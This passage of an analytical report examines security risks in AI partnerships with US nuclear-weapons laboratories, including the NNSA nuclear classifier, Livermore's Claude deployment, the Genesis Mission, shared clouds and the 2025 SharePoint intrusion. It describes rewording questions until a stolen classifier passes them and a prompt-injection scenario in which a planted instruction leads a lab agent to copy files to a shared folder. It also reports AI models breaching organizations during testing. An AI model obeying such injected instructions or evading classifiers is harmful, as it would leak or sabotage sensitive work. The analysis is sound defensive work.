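The indicator list probably contains little that weapon designers in Russia or China do not already know, because NNSA officials wrote it knowing that it would leave the government. But if it named one obscure technique and left out a similar one, designers in a less advanced weapons program might guess which of the two works. Officials have to make a trade-off, since a more precise list makes a better classifier but would also reveal more if stolen.

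The classifier only labels conversations, so a stolen copy would not explain how to build anything. But a thief could practice on it, as on stolen weights, by rewording a question until the classifier labeled it benign and then using that wording on the real Claude. Stolen test prompts would also help a thief find such wording, especially the dozen or so that the classifier missed, unless Anthropic has since fixed those gaps.

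Flagged conversations are more worrying because they come from real people. Most would be false alarms from students, journalists and analysts, but a weapons scientist's legitimate question could also be flagged, because it could closely resemble what the classifier is meant to find. A spy who obtained the flagged conversations would have much less to sort through, since the classifier would already have picked them out of millions of others. It is not public whether the monitored traffic included any from a weapons laboratory.

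The design limits the potential damage fairly well. Because the test prompts were synthetic, the NNSA did not need to see customers' chats, and Anthropic did not need to see classified answers. The indicators went into a classifier that is separate from Claude, so someone who stole only Claude's weights would not necessarily get them. But the thief could also run Claude without the classifier, so the NNSA's work makes Claude safer for Anthropic to offer to the public without making a stolen copy safer.

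Anthropic wanted other companies to build similar classifiers and promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. If it also shares the NNSA's list of indicators, the list could be stolen from more places, though what a thief could learn would still depend on what the NNSA put in it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's way round classified knowledge

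The Frontier Model Forum held workshops with nuclear-security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports the experts' view that it is hard to make progress on nuclear risks without deep expertise and access to highly classified information, the same problem that had led Anthropic to the NNSA. The report proposes studying an earlier step instead, the physical and cyber security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. On this view, the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so companies should worry less about the weapon-design information in a model and more about whether the model could help someone rob or sabotage a nuclear facility.

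This makes sense for terrorists, who have no nuclear material. It helps less against the states most likely to spy on Los Alamos or Livermore, which already have the material and would want to know how American designs work and age. Companies also still face some secrecy after the change of subject, since the Forum itself notes that much of the information about a site's weaknesses is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design realistic tests.

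The experts' first concern about AI itself was that a model could infer a facility's vulnerabilities by combining scattered public facts about it, such as its layout and suppliers. In the past, people often had to request records of these facts and combine them by hand. The same technique would work on the questions that laboratory employees type into a chatbot.

### Livermore's use of Claude

In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore gave its entire staff of about 10,000 access to Claude for Enterprise, the version Anthropic sells to large organizations. FedScoop reported that this followed a pilot and a March event where thousands of the laboratory's scientists tried the company's tools. Anthropic listed uses such as fusion research, writing code, and analyzing data after a nuclear or chemical release. It also mentioned "nuclear deterrence" and said that a single query could include hundreds of documents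 or more than 100,000 lines of code.

It is unclear whether any of this happens on classified networks. Anthropic wrote that Claude could help teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", which could mean a classified version of Claude or people with clearances using the ordinary version for their unclassified work. The second reading is more likely, since neither Anthropic nor the laboratory has described a classified installation like the one on Venado.

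Employees who follow the rules can still give away more than they intend. Suppose that, over a month, four Livermore employees ask Claude for help:

- An engineer asks why a certain kind of rubber stiffens as it ages.
- A programmer wants to fix a script that measures cracks in X-ray images of seals.
- A buyer needs a polite email to hurry a rubber supplier.
- A manager asks Claude to move a project schedule from spring to autumn.

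None of these requests is secret, but someone who read all four could guess that the laboratory has a problem with an aging seal, how it inspects the seal, who makes the replacement and that the replacement is late. U.S. classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal separately. However, somebody has to see the collection to classify it, and the four employees see only their own questions. A filter that checks one prompt at a time would also miss the pattern, which is visible only to someone who can read the logs for the whole laboratory.

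If half of Livermore's staff asked four questions each working day, they would produce about 5 million prompts a year. Until recently, that volume would have protected the laboratory, because it is far more than a team of analysts could read. A foreign intelligence service could now use a capable language model to search all the prompts for a supplier's name or signs of delay. It could use its own model, so no American company would notice the search.

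Anthropic said that Livermore's version has single sign-on (one laboratory login for all services), role-based access controls, audit logs and end-to-end encryption. These should make it harder to get in with a stolen password or to intercept prompts on their way to the server. Encryption helps much less against an intruder on the server itself, because Claude has to process the prompt in readable form. The audit logs could expose an intruder, but they also tie each action to a named employee. The risk depends mostly on who runs the server and how long it keeps the text, and Anthropic did not cover either in its announcement.

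An official chatbot is still probably safer than none, because many scientists would otherwise paste code into personal accounts, where the laboratory could not set the access rules or investigate a leak. But if the pattern of questions in a project would interest a spy, that work belongs on an internal model like the one on Venado, even if each question is unclassified.

### After the break with the Pentagon

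The arrangements with Livermore and the NNSA came into doubt on February 27, 2026, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. At the time, Claude was available across Livermore and at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and FedScoop found that Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding.

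A week later, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The outcome of that review is not public, so it is unclear whether Livermore's staff still have access to Claude or whether the NNSA still tests it.

On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the government-wide ban that had led to the review, along with Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation, made under a different law, that keeps the company out of military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin's ruling matters more to the NNSA because the Energy Department now appears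 free to use Claude, though it does not have to. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that even the Pentagon may still choose another supplier under Lin's ruling.

The Pentagon also ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems, with priority for systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The order covers the military's side of the nuclear mission, not the NNSA laboratories. A second version, dated April 2 and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), moved the deadline to September 29 and dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

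The label says little about whether spies could get into Claude, because the dispute was about what the military could do with it. The appeals court's majority worried instead about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Some government users did lose access to Claude in 2026, but because of the government's own actions. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone, and they stayed offline for more than two weeks, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Later that month, DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that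 the dispute had reached the National Security Agency, which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Defenders who relied on Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, would have lost it overnight while attackers kept whatever tools they had.

OpenAI's o3 on Venado would keep running through an interruption like the one in June, because the laboratory has its own copy of the weights. A presidential order to stop using a company's technology would apply to that copy too, but the laboratory could plan the shutdown.

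Changing suppliers in a hurry creates its own security problems. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported that in the first days some contractors and federally funded laboratories froze new uses of Claude, rushed to evaluate other models, or separated their accounts and data by contract. Separation is good practice because an intruder with one account would see less. Rushing is riskier because a laboratory that leaves in a few weeks may forget to cancel an API key, and its old prompts may remain with the former supplier while staff upload the same code and documents to a new one. For a time, two companies would hold the material that a spy wants. Employees who miss the old tool may also go back to it on a personal account.

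It can also be hard to find everything that needs removing. FedScoop pointed out that agencies can get Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir, and that an official inventory might list only those companies. One expert told The Star that contractors might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A laboratory would face the same problem if someone discovered a serious flaw in the product and it had to find every copy quickly.

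The nuclear classifier does not depend on any federal contract, because it runs on Anthropic's own systems and checks its customers' conversations. But people find new ways to phrase dangerous questions, and newer models can give better answers, so someone with access to classified nuclear information needs to update the classifier's indicators. If the NNSA stopped testing Claude in February 2026, its specialists have not examined the much stronger models Anthropic has released since, and Anthropic cannot fully replace those specialists.

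## The Genesis Mission: shared data, a classified cloud and AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic each made their own arrangements with the weapons laboratories. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, aims to bring the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and outside partners together on one platform. The danger depends less on the number of partners than on which parts of the program involve the NNSA's work and what connects those parts to everything else. Wentz had argued that every new partner and cloud connection gives intruders another way in, and Genesis has added hundreds of partners, but most of them do civilian research and have no obvious need for an account on a weapons network.

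### The executive order and its platform

Trump's order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the program to the Manhattan Project. It makes the energy secretary responsible for an "American Science and Security Platform", which would combine the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial clouds, AI agents, AI models for particular sciences, data from government and private owners, and equipment that can run experiments or make parts under AI control. The NNSA was part of the plan from the start, since the resources Trump wanted to combine included "production plants, and national security sites".

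The secretary had 90 days to list the available computers, including those of industry partners. Within 120 days, the department had to choose the first data and models and plan how to bring in more from universities, companies and other agencies. It had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

The order is brief on security. The platform must meet existing standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and outside collaborators must pass vetting and follow "stringent" rules on access to data. For federal agencies that contribute data, the order only encourages suitable protections. The agencies that have joined Genesis include NASA, the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Agencies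 have other legal duties to protect their systems, but intruders have still got in. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story from November, mentioned at least six recently disclosed incidents in the federal government besides the Cloud One breach, including two at the FBI and one that affected at least two spy agencies.

The American Science Cloud, about which Wentz made several forecasts, predates Trump's order. Congress provided for it in section 50404 of the July 2025 budget law. The order does not use the name, but its platform would do much the same job on a larger scale, and the department soon treated the two efforts as one. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in awards that December, mostly to national laboratories. They included $30 million for Argonne, a civilian laboratory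 near Chicago, to work on the "transformational" AI models the department had sought under section 50404. The American Institute of Physics described the $320 million as money to begin building the Genesis platform. The science cloud is therefore probably best understood as the open part of that platform, for research that many organizations may see.

### The companies that signed

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations. The signatories included four frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and makers of chips and computers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, also signed, as did several start-ups and a foundation that runs prize competitions.

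Signing an agreement did not give a company access to a laboratory's network. In its statement about Genesis, published by Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026), Google referred to "exploring research collaborations" in areas such as fusion, new materials and earth science. Anthropic's agreement came into doubt two months later, when Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology.

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), which marks the program's first anniversary, values the AI tools and computing contributed by members of a Genesis Mission Consortium at $2.5 billion. Security depends partly on whether scientists have to send their data and questions to a company's data center to use those tools or can run them on the laboratory's own machines.

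### What exists after a year

Genesis had grown to 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October 2026, according to the department. One call for proposals in March, worth $293 million, drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Oak Ridge, a civilian laboratory in Tennessee, has a new supercomputer, Lux, for the program, which went from plan to operation in less than a year. It is harder to tell how much of the shared platform works. The order requires a yearly report to the president on this, but does not require anyone to publish it.

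The department's two example projects are civilian, but both could interest a foreign intelligence service. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven, is supposed to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. A model that quickly finds the scenarios in which a grid fails would help anyone planning to attack it. Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, has 32 partners and covers nuclear power plants from design and licensing to operation. It could bring together the kind of scattered facts about nuclear facilities that worried experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops.

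The weapons laboratories also lead 13 projects on this civilian side, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, July 2026). This part of Genesis comes closest to Wentz's "grey zones". Someone who studies how metals behave in a reactor may also know how they behave in a warhead, and may use the same email account and unclassified computer for both parts of the job. An intruder who got in through a partner in a minerals project could find calendars, travel plans and half-finished code from other work. Whether this is possible depends on how carefully the laboratories separate the projects' accounts and storage, and they have good reasons not to publish the details.

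The NNSA's own first use of Genesis was for Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories and the Kansas City plant designed with AI and made with 3D printing. They dropped it twice in May 2026 from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. In June, NNSA (2026) announced that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, and called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The designers used Venado and El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer. Both do classified work, so the NNSA could demonstrate the platform on the weapons complex's own machines, without a cloud that universities and companies share. The agency did not name the AI models, so it is unclear whether o3 contributed.

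The Genesis Mission therefore includes systems that may have little connection to one another. A breach at one of the 369 institutions would not give anyone a login on Venado, even though both are part of the program.

The NNSA also described Genesis as "an interconnected web of national laboratory supercomputers", which suggests that data might one day pass between Lux and Venado. This would not require an ordinary network connection. Classified systems can use one-way transfer devices, often called data diodes, whose hardware lets data in and physically cannot send anything back. Scientists on the classified side could then use open research without their own files leaving the system. A diode does not make the incoming files safe, which matters more once AI agents start reading them.

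### The Secret/Restricted Data cloud

Six days after announcing Aires Tide, the NNSA introduced a cloud service for Secret/Restricted Data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process such data. Authorization means an official has reviewed a system's protections and accepted the remaining risk. "Enterprise" presumably means the approval covers the whole weapons complex, so sites such as Los Alamos and Pantex don't each have to repeat the review.

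The authorization does not cover Top Secret information. Some weapon data also carries extra labels, known as Sigma categories, that restrict it to people with a specific need for it. The NNSA did not say which Sigma categories the cloud may hold. The cloud would be a valuable target even if it held only ordinary component drawings, but it would be far more valuable if it held complete weapon designs.

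NNSA listed three kinds of work for the cloud: product development and digital engineering, computing and simulation, and data analytics. The cloud will also host the agency's "inaugural Genesis Mission workloads". Since Aires Tide came earlier, "inaugural" probably means the first Genesis work in the cloud. The cloud lets "design and production agencies", meaning the laboratories and the plants, use the same tools. When a Sandia engineer changes a drawing, staff at the Kansas City plant could see the new version at once instead of waiting for a file.

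The NNSA already had a classified network between its sites before the shared cloud, and scientists at Livermore and Sandia use Venado from their own desks. But a network that carries files between separately run systems keeps some of the barriers between them. An intruder at one site still has to get past the next site's administrators, passwords and software. In a shared cloud, several sites may depend on the same login service, storage and administrators. The NNSA said the cloud maintains "boundaries" between the agencies that use it, but boundaries in a cloud are mostly software settings, and whoever controls the settings can change them.

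A shared cloud also has security advantages. Engineers have less need to carry portable drives between systems, the route used in Stuxnet and the 2008 flash-drive breach. One team can install a fix for everyone, and one set of logs can show that the same account opened files from three sites in an hour. A small plant with a few security staff would probably struggle to match Amazon's engineers. Moving to a well-run cloud may reduce such a plant's risk, even though it increases what someone could steal in one place.

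The cloud's degree of isolation matters more than any of this, and the NNSA did not describe it when announcing the service. Amazon has run separate regions for secret and top-secret government data for years, with no connection to the internet, and the new cloud probably uses something similar. The agency also did not say who administers the cloud. If Amazon employees can create accounts or move data, they are in much the same position as the cleared OpenAI researchers at Los Alamos, but with broader powers. Contractors already run every laboratory, so private administrators would not be new in principle, but a few cloud administrators might have access to systems at every site.

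### How a supplier's breach reaches its customers

Wentz's main example of an intruder who enters through a partner was Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. Microsoft (2025) reported that since late 2024 the group had stolen API keys from companies that manage other organizations' cloud applications, data or administrator passwords, and had used the keys to enter those organizations' systems. Once inside, it gathered material on subjects such as U.S. government policy and law-enforcement investigations. It also created new user accounts and erased the logs of its own actions.

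The group's best-known victim in the United States is probably the Treasury Department. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* connects Silk Typhoon to the intrusions there. In the case the Treasury disclosed in December 2024, the intruders had obtained a key from BeyondTrust, which provided remote technical support, and used it to reach employees' computers and some unclassified documents.

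Suppose that a start-up in a Genesis project cleans up experimental data, and that a laboratory gives it a key to the project's storage. A thief who breaks into the start-up and finds the key can use it to log in to the laboratory. The login would look legitimate, except perhaps for a slightly odd hour, because the key is valid and belongs to a known partner. If the laboratory limited the key to one folder and made it expire every day, the thief gets little, but if it let the key open the whole storage system and set no expiry date, everything stored there is only as secure as the start-up.

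Microsoft also found that the group gained access to applications an organization had already approved, added its own passwords to them, and used their permissions to read email and files. Research groups approve many small applications like these, for scheduling, sharing notes or transferring data, and rarely review them. The group also tried passwords that employees had accidentally left in public code repositories. Scientists in open projects publish a lot of code, so a program with 297 projects gives them many chances to make this mistake.

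Microsoft had not seen Silk Typhoon attack Microsoft cloud services directly. The group went through less protected organizations around them, as Wentz expects thieves to do when the laboratories harden their systems. But the group used the stolen keys mostly against state and local governments and technology companies, and Microsoft named no weapons laboratory among the victims. The method also depends on a connection between supplier and customer, so a key stolen from a Genesis partner might open a laboratory's unclassified storage, but not an air-gapped network.

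A supplier's weakness can also spread without stolen keys. In the 2025 SharePoint intrusion, which reached the NNSA, the attackers used flaws in software that many organizations run on their own servers.

### Cloud One and the control plane

A stolen key usually gives access to some of a customer's data, but access to a cloud's control plane, its administrative layer, can expose much more. In November 2026, news broke that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. One Reuters source said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote.

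Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Its applications handle pay and maintenance records, collect radar data for the air defense of North America, and track bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Someone who broke into the payroll application would normally see only payroll data, but an intruder in the control plane might be able to create an account with access to all of these applications, copy their storage or shut them down. According to The Straits Times, the intruders could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or followed the movement of spare parts, but it is not known whether they did. Reuters could not establish who they were or whether they took any data.

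ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an Associated Press story from the next day, reported that the breach was a minor nuisance and did not affect classified or mission-critical systems. It attributed this to one anonymous person who knew about the incident. The Air Force declined to comment, though the Pentagon has said in general terms that its mission-critical operations are secure. The claim about classified systems is plausible because they normally run separately from unclassified ones, but no named official has confirmed it.

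The Associated Press dates the intrusion to early 2026, while Reuters' sources said the Air Force discovered it within the past month or so, during work to upgrade the system. If both are right, the intrusion went unnoticed for much of the year. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders publicly claimed a "100% success rate" in keeping attackers out.

Part of the damage came from the response. The Air Force paused the transfer of more applications to the platform, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff could not update the applications already there, just as technology companies disclosed a new batch of serious flaws. When systems are separate, defenders can isolate one and keep repairing the others. After an intruder reaches the control plane of a shared cloud, defenders no longer know which accounts and settings to trust, and may have to freeze everything. If that happened in the NNSA's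 cloud, engineers at the laboratories and the plants could lose their shared tools on the same day, even if the intruder had stolen nothing.

Rushing a repair is risky when many people depend on one system. In November, officials said their repairs to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network, made after AI found problems in it, were a likely reason for a grounding of aircraft that month. AI is making it harder to decide whether to rush a repair because it finds flaws faster than administrators can safely test the fixes.

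Amazon has a part in both Cloud One and the NNSA's cloud, but Reuters did not connect the flaw to any of the four providers, so the two clouds do not necessarily share a weakness. If the NNSA's control plane is as isolated as its data should be, an outsider would need an insider or a tampered update to reach it. The laboratories' unclassified clouds are more comparable to Cloud One, since their administrators may well work over internet-connected networks.

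### What the number of partners shows

A simple calculation makes the case against adding partners look strong. Suppose that each partner has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in any year. The chance that all *n* partners avoid a breach that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 10 percent for 5 partners and about 38 percent for 24, the number that signed agreements in December 2025.

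The last column of the table adds the assumption that only one breach in twenty reaches anything sensitive at a laboratory. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Partners | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Chance of at least one that reaches sensitive material |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 38% | 2.4% |
| 369 (every institution in Genesis) | 99.9% | 31% |

The middle column is a bad measure of the danger to the laboratories, because a breach at a partner could expose only the sales department's email. To reach a laboratory's data, the thief would also need to find a working key or account that gives access to something worth taking. Laboratories divide up access to prevent this, so a university that studies battery materials should not be able to open files about plutonium. One in twenty may be far too high for most of the 369 institutions and too low for a company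 that manages a laboratory's passwords.

The formula also ignores differences between suppliers. A company that runs AI models on a laboratory's research data has a more sensitive role than one that sells it office furniture. The weapons laboratories already had thousands of suppliers before Genesis. By the formula, a breach somewhere among them was already almost certain every year, which wrongly implies that the 24 new partners would add practically nothing to the risk.

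The assumption that breaches are independent is also doubtful, because many of the partners probably rent computers from the same few clouds and use the same login services. In an extreme case, all 24 partners are safe unless their common login provider fails, which has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 2 percent instead of 38 percent, but any failure affects all 24 partners at once. The average number of breached partners per year is 24 × 0.02, or 0.48, in both cases. A laboratory can cut off one partner for a week and carry on, but if it has to cut off all of them at once, much of the shared research stops, and investigators have 24 sets of logs to read.

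The number of partners is therefore only weak evidence for Wentz's first claim. Amazon's access might matter more than that of a hundred universities. A list of the keys and administrator accounts that outsiders hold, and what each gives access to, would be a much better guide, and the laboratories can compile one themselves.

### AI agents with their own credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as an account or an API key, for each system it uses. An agent helping with a materials experiment might search a database, start a simulation on a supercomputer, book time on an instrument and write up the results. A scientist would do the same things with the same permissions, but an agent can work all night and open thousands of files. Its credentials are also an attractive target for theft, especially if the laboratory has given it broad access so that it can work without repeated approvals.

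An attacker may not need to steal them. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness prompt injection, and developers have reduced the problem without eliminating it. Suppose a laboratory's agent is collecting measurements of how an alloy corrodes. One of the files comes from a university account that a spy has hijacked, and the spy has placed an instruction among the numbers for any AI reading the file to copy the rest of the project into a folder open to all partners. If the agent obeys, the spy can read the copied files there.

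In this example the laboratory's own agent used valid credentials to open files it had permission to read and put them where it had permission to write, so nobody had to break in. Computer scientists have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person. Setting permissions for each system separately would not stop it, since the harm comes from combining permissions. The laboratory could deny the agent that reads outside files access to internal ones, or require a person to approve anything that leaves the project. Both measures make the agent slower and less useful, and people may stop reading approval requests carefully once they get hundreds a day.

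There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a national laboratory. Agents can also cause trouble without an outsider trying to mislead them. Anthropic's models breached three organizations during testing in 2026, as Kelley reported in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

A hidden instruction in an imported data set could enter a closed network, even through a one-way device, and affect what an agent does inside. It could not send secrets to the internet, and the attacker would not know whether the file had arrived, which agent had read it or what that agent could do. This makes theft very difficult. Sabotage is the more realistic worry, because an instruction to discard certain results or change a constant can work without sending anything back to the attacker. An agent that serves several teams and remembers what it has read may also answer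 one team's question with another team's secret, which the first team may not be allowed to see.

Even an agent that follows its instructions can create a secret by accident. In the example of the aging seal at Livermore, a spy had to read four employees' questions together to see the problem. An agent that summarizes a whole program for the program's manager routinely combines information in this way. The summary could need a higher classification than any of the documents behind it, and the agent might save it on the system where it found them, which may not be approved for that level.

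Agents can also help with security. An agent monitoring logs might detect that a partner's key, normally used to open ten files a day, has been used to open ten thousand, and could block the key within seconds. But agents also make such a jump harder to detect, because many of them routinely open ten thousand files a day. If a laboratory gives each agent its own account instead of letting it use a scientist's, investigators can at least tell whether the agent or the scientist took a given action.

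The Energy Department plans to use many more agents. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, wants them to connect today's supercomputers with future quantum computers. He called this "an internet of science" in Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), and was still promoting the idea in November, when Zhang interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). On December 3, Dille reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026) that the department was already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working toward a broader network of them.

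Some of these systems will act on physical equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) described a network of four laboratories that combines robotics, automation and data analysis for biology. The executive order called for a review of facilities where AI could direct experiments and manufacturing. At a plant that makes weapon parts, a misled agent could damage a component as well as a file. The NNSA inspects its parts closely and would probably catch most such errors. When he announced Aires Tide, Administrator Brandon Williams spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly at the center".

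It is unclear how far Gil's network will extend into the weapons complex. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are national laboratories, but they answer to the NNSA, which has its own administrator and its own classified cloud. Los Alamos is getting two supercomputers designed for agentic AI, so agents will probably work on weapons problems whether or not those agents join the wider network. Outsiders will have great difficulty reaching them if they stay behind the air gap. The agents in the laboratories' open projects are more exposed, since they will read files from hundreds of institutions and some will have credentials for the laboratories' unclassified systems.

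## The 2025 SharePoint intrusion and the nuclear sites' security record

In July 2025 hackers broke into computers at the NNSA through SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organizations use to store and share documents. A trade publication later reported a breach of the Kansas City plant, also through SharePoint. No AI company had any part in this, and there is no public evidence that an AI partnership has let an intruder into a nuclear-weapons site. The case still matters to the partnerships because much of the new AI work takes place on unclassified networks, almost certainly the kind the hackers entered.

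### How the attack worked

Customers can run SharePoint on their own servers ("on premises") or pay Microsoft to run it in the cloud. Only the on-premises version had the flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how attackers used two of them together, one to get past the login without a password and the other to run any code on the server.

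The attackers sent the server a specially built web request that uploaded a small script, which sent back the server's machine keys. SharePoint uses these keys to sign some of the data it gives to a visitor's browser, so that it can detect any changes when the data comes back. Someone with a copy of the keys can sign their own data, and the server will accept it. Stolen keys would therefore still work after an administrator fixed the original flaw. Eye Security, a firm that noticed the mass attacks early, warned that "patching alone is not enough", according to Krebs on Security (2025). Administrators also had to replace the keys and restart the web server.

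| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Contestants demonstrate the two flaws at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition in Berlin |
| July 7 | Attackers make the earliest attempts that Microsoft has found |
| July 8 | Microsoft's regular update fixes the flaws only partly, and attackers get around it |
| July 18 | Eye Security sees large-scale attacks, and attackers reach the Energy Department |
| July 19 | Microsoft publishes a warning |
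| July 20–21 | Microsoft releases full fixes, ending with the 2016 edition |
| July 22 | Microsoft blames three groups based in China, and the NNSA confirms that it is a victim |
| Early August | Federal responders are at the Kansas City plant |

The revision history in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) first mentions a fix on July 20, though several news reports say Microsoft fixed the flaws on July 19. The fix for the 2016 edition came on July 21. The attackers who reached the Energy Department on July 18 were therefore using a zero-day, a flaw with no complete fix, and even a server with every available update installed would have been exposed.

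Microsoft also said that its antivirus software would stop attackers who had no login, if the customer had connected it to SharePoint and turned on its fullest scanning mode. Customers unable to do this could disconnect the server from the internet. It is not publicly known whether the department's servers had the antivirus protection.

Two of the three groups that Microsoft named, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, work for the Chinese state. Linen Typhoon has stolen intellectual property since 2012, mostly from organizations connected to government, defense and human rights, while Violet Typhoon concentrates on espionage. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China, and could not determine the group's goals.

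Storm-2603's attacks show how an intruder can use one document server to reach a whole network. The group turned off the antivirus software, copied passwords from the server's memory and used them to log in to other machines. It then changed network-wide administrative settings to distribute ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. No public evidence suggests that this happened at the NNSA.

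### The Energy Department's account

In a statement to Reuters, carried by The Jerusalem Post, the department said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems", including some at the NNSA, and that it was restoring all of them. It did not say how many. In August, spokesperson Ben Dietderich told ProPublica that the department knew of "no sensitive or classified information that was compromised". An unnamed person had said much the same in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025).

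The claim about classified information is easy to believe because the attackers targeted servers reachable from the internet, and the classified networks are not connected to it. The claim about sensitive information is less certain because a document server at a weapons agency could easily hold nuclear-adjacent information, such as staff lists or purchase orders. The servers may have held little of interest, or the intruders may have taken the keys and planned to come back for the documents. Dietderich spoke within weeks of the intrusion and only about what the department knew then.

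The Jerusalem Post also quoted a spokesperson who said the malware had been "isolated to business networks only". The department used almost the same words about the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020, so the newspaper may have repeated an old statement by mistake, and the quotation is weak evidence about what happened in 2025.

### The Kansas City plant

The Kansas City National Security Campus, which Honeywell runs for the NNSA, makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in U.S. nuclear weapons. In October 2025 CSO Online, a trade publication for security managers, reported that foreign hackers had breached the plant through SharePoint. Other outlets summarized that report and did not independently confirm the breach.

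Summaries of the intrusion give different dates. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* and Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws* put it in August, while Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* puts it in July. The passages Slashdot quotes from the CSO report give a date only for the response, stating that federal personnel, including some from the National Security Agency, were at the plant by early August. Responders normally arrive after a break-in, so the August date may refer to their arrival rather than the intrusion.

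Kansas City was therefore probably one of the sites that attackers reached in July, not the victim of a separate attack. Intruders may also have stolen the plant's machine keys in July and used them to return in August, which would make both dates partly right, but no public evidence shows which account is correct.

The date affects how much blame the plant deserves. Several summaries call the flaws "unpatched", which suggests carelessness. If the hackers got in on July 18, the plant could not have installed a full fix because Microsoft had not released one. If they got in through the same flaws in August, the plant had left those flaws open for more than a week after Microsoft released a full fix, when the attacks were widely known in the industry.

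The government does not seem to have confirmed the Kansas City breach separately. Eberly writes that the plant confirmed an attack on July 22, but according to Slashdot, the confirmation came from the NNSA and was about the agency itself. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* cites the Energy Department as saying the breach affected "a very small number of systems", but that phrase comes from the department's July statement about all of its sites.

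It is also unclear who broke in. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the wider wave of attacks but did not say who had entered Kansas City. The claim that the intruder was Russian comes from one unnamed person involved in the plant's investigation. That person would have been closer to the evidence than Microsoft, but nobody outside can check the account. Resecurity, a security firm that tracked the attacks, thought the evidence pointed mainly to Chinese state groups but did not rule out Russians. It suggested that Russian criminals could have worked out the method after the competition in May or copied it once it became public.

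By late July many groups could exploit the same SharePoint flaws, so the method of entry is weak evidence of who the intruders were. Two groups could also have entered the same server. The present evidence doesn't support a description much more specific than "foreign hackers."

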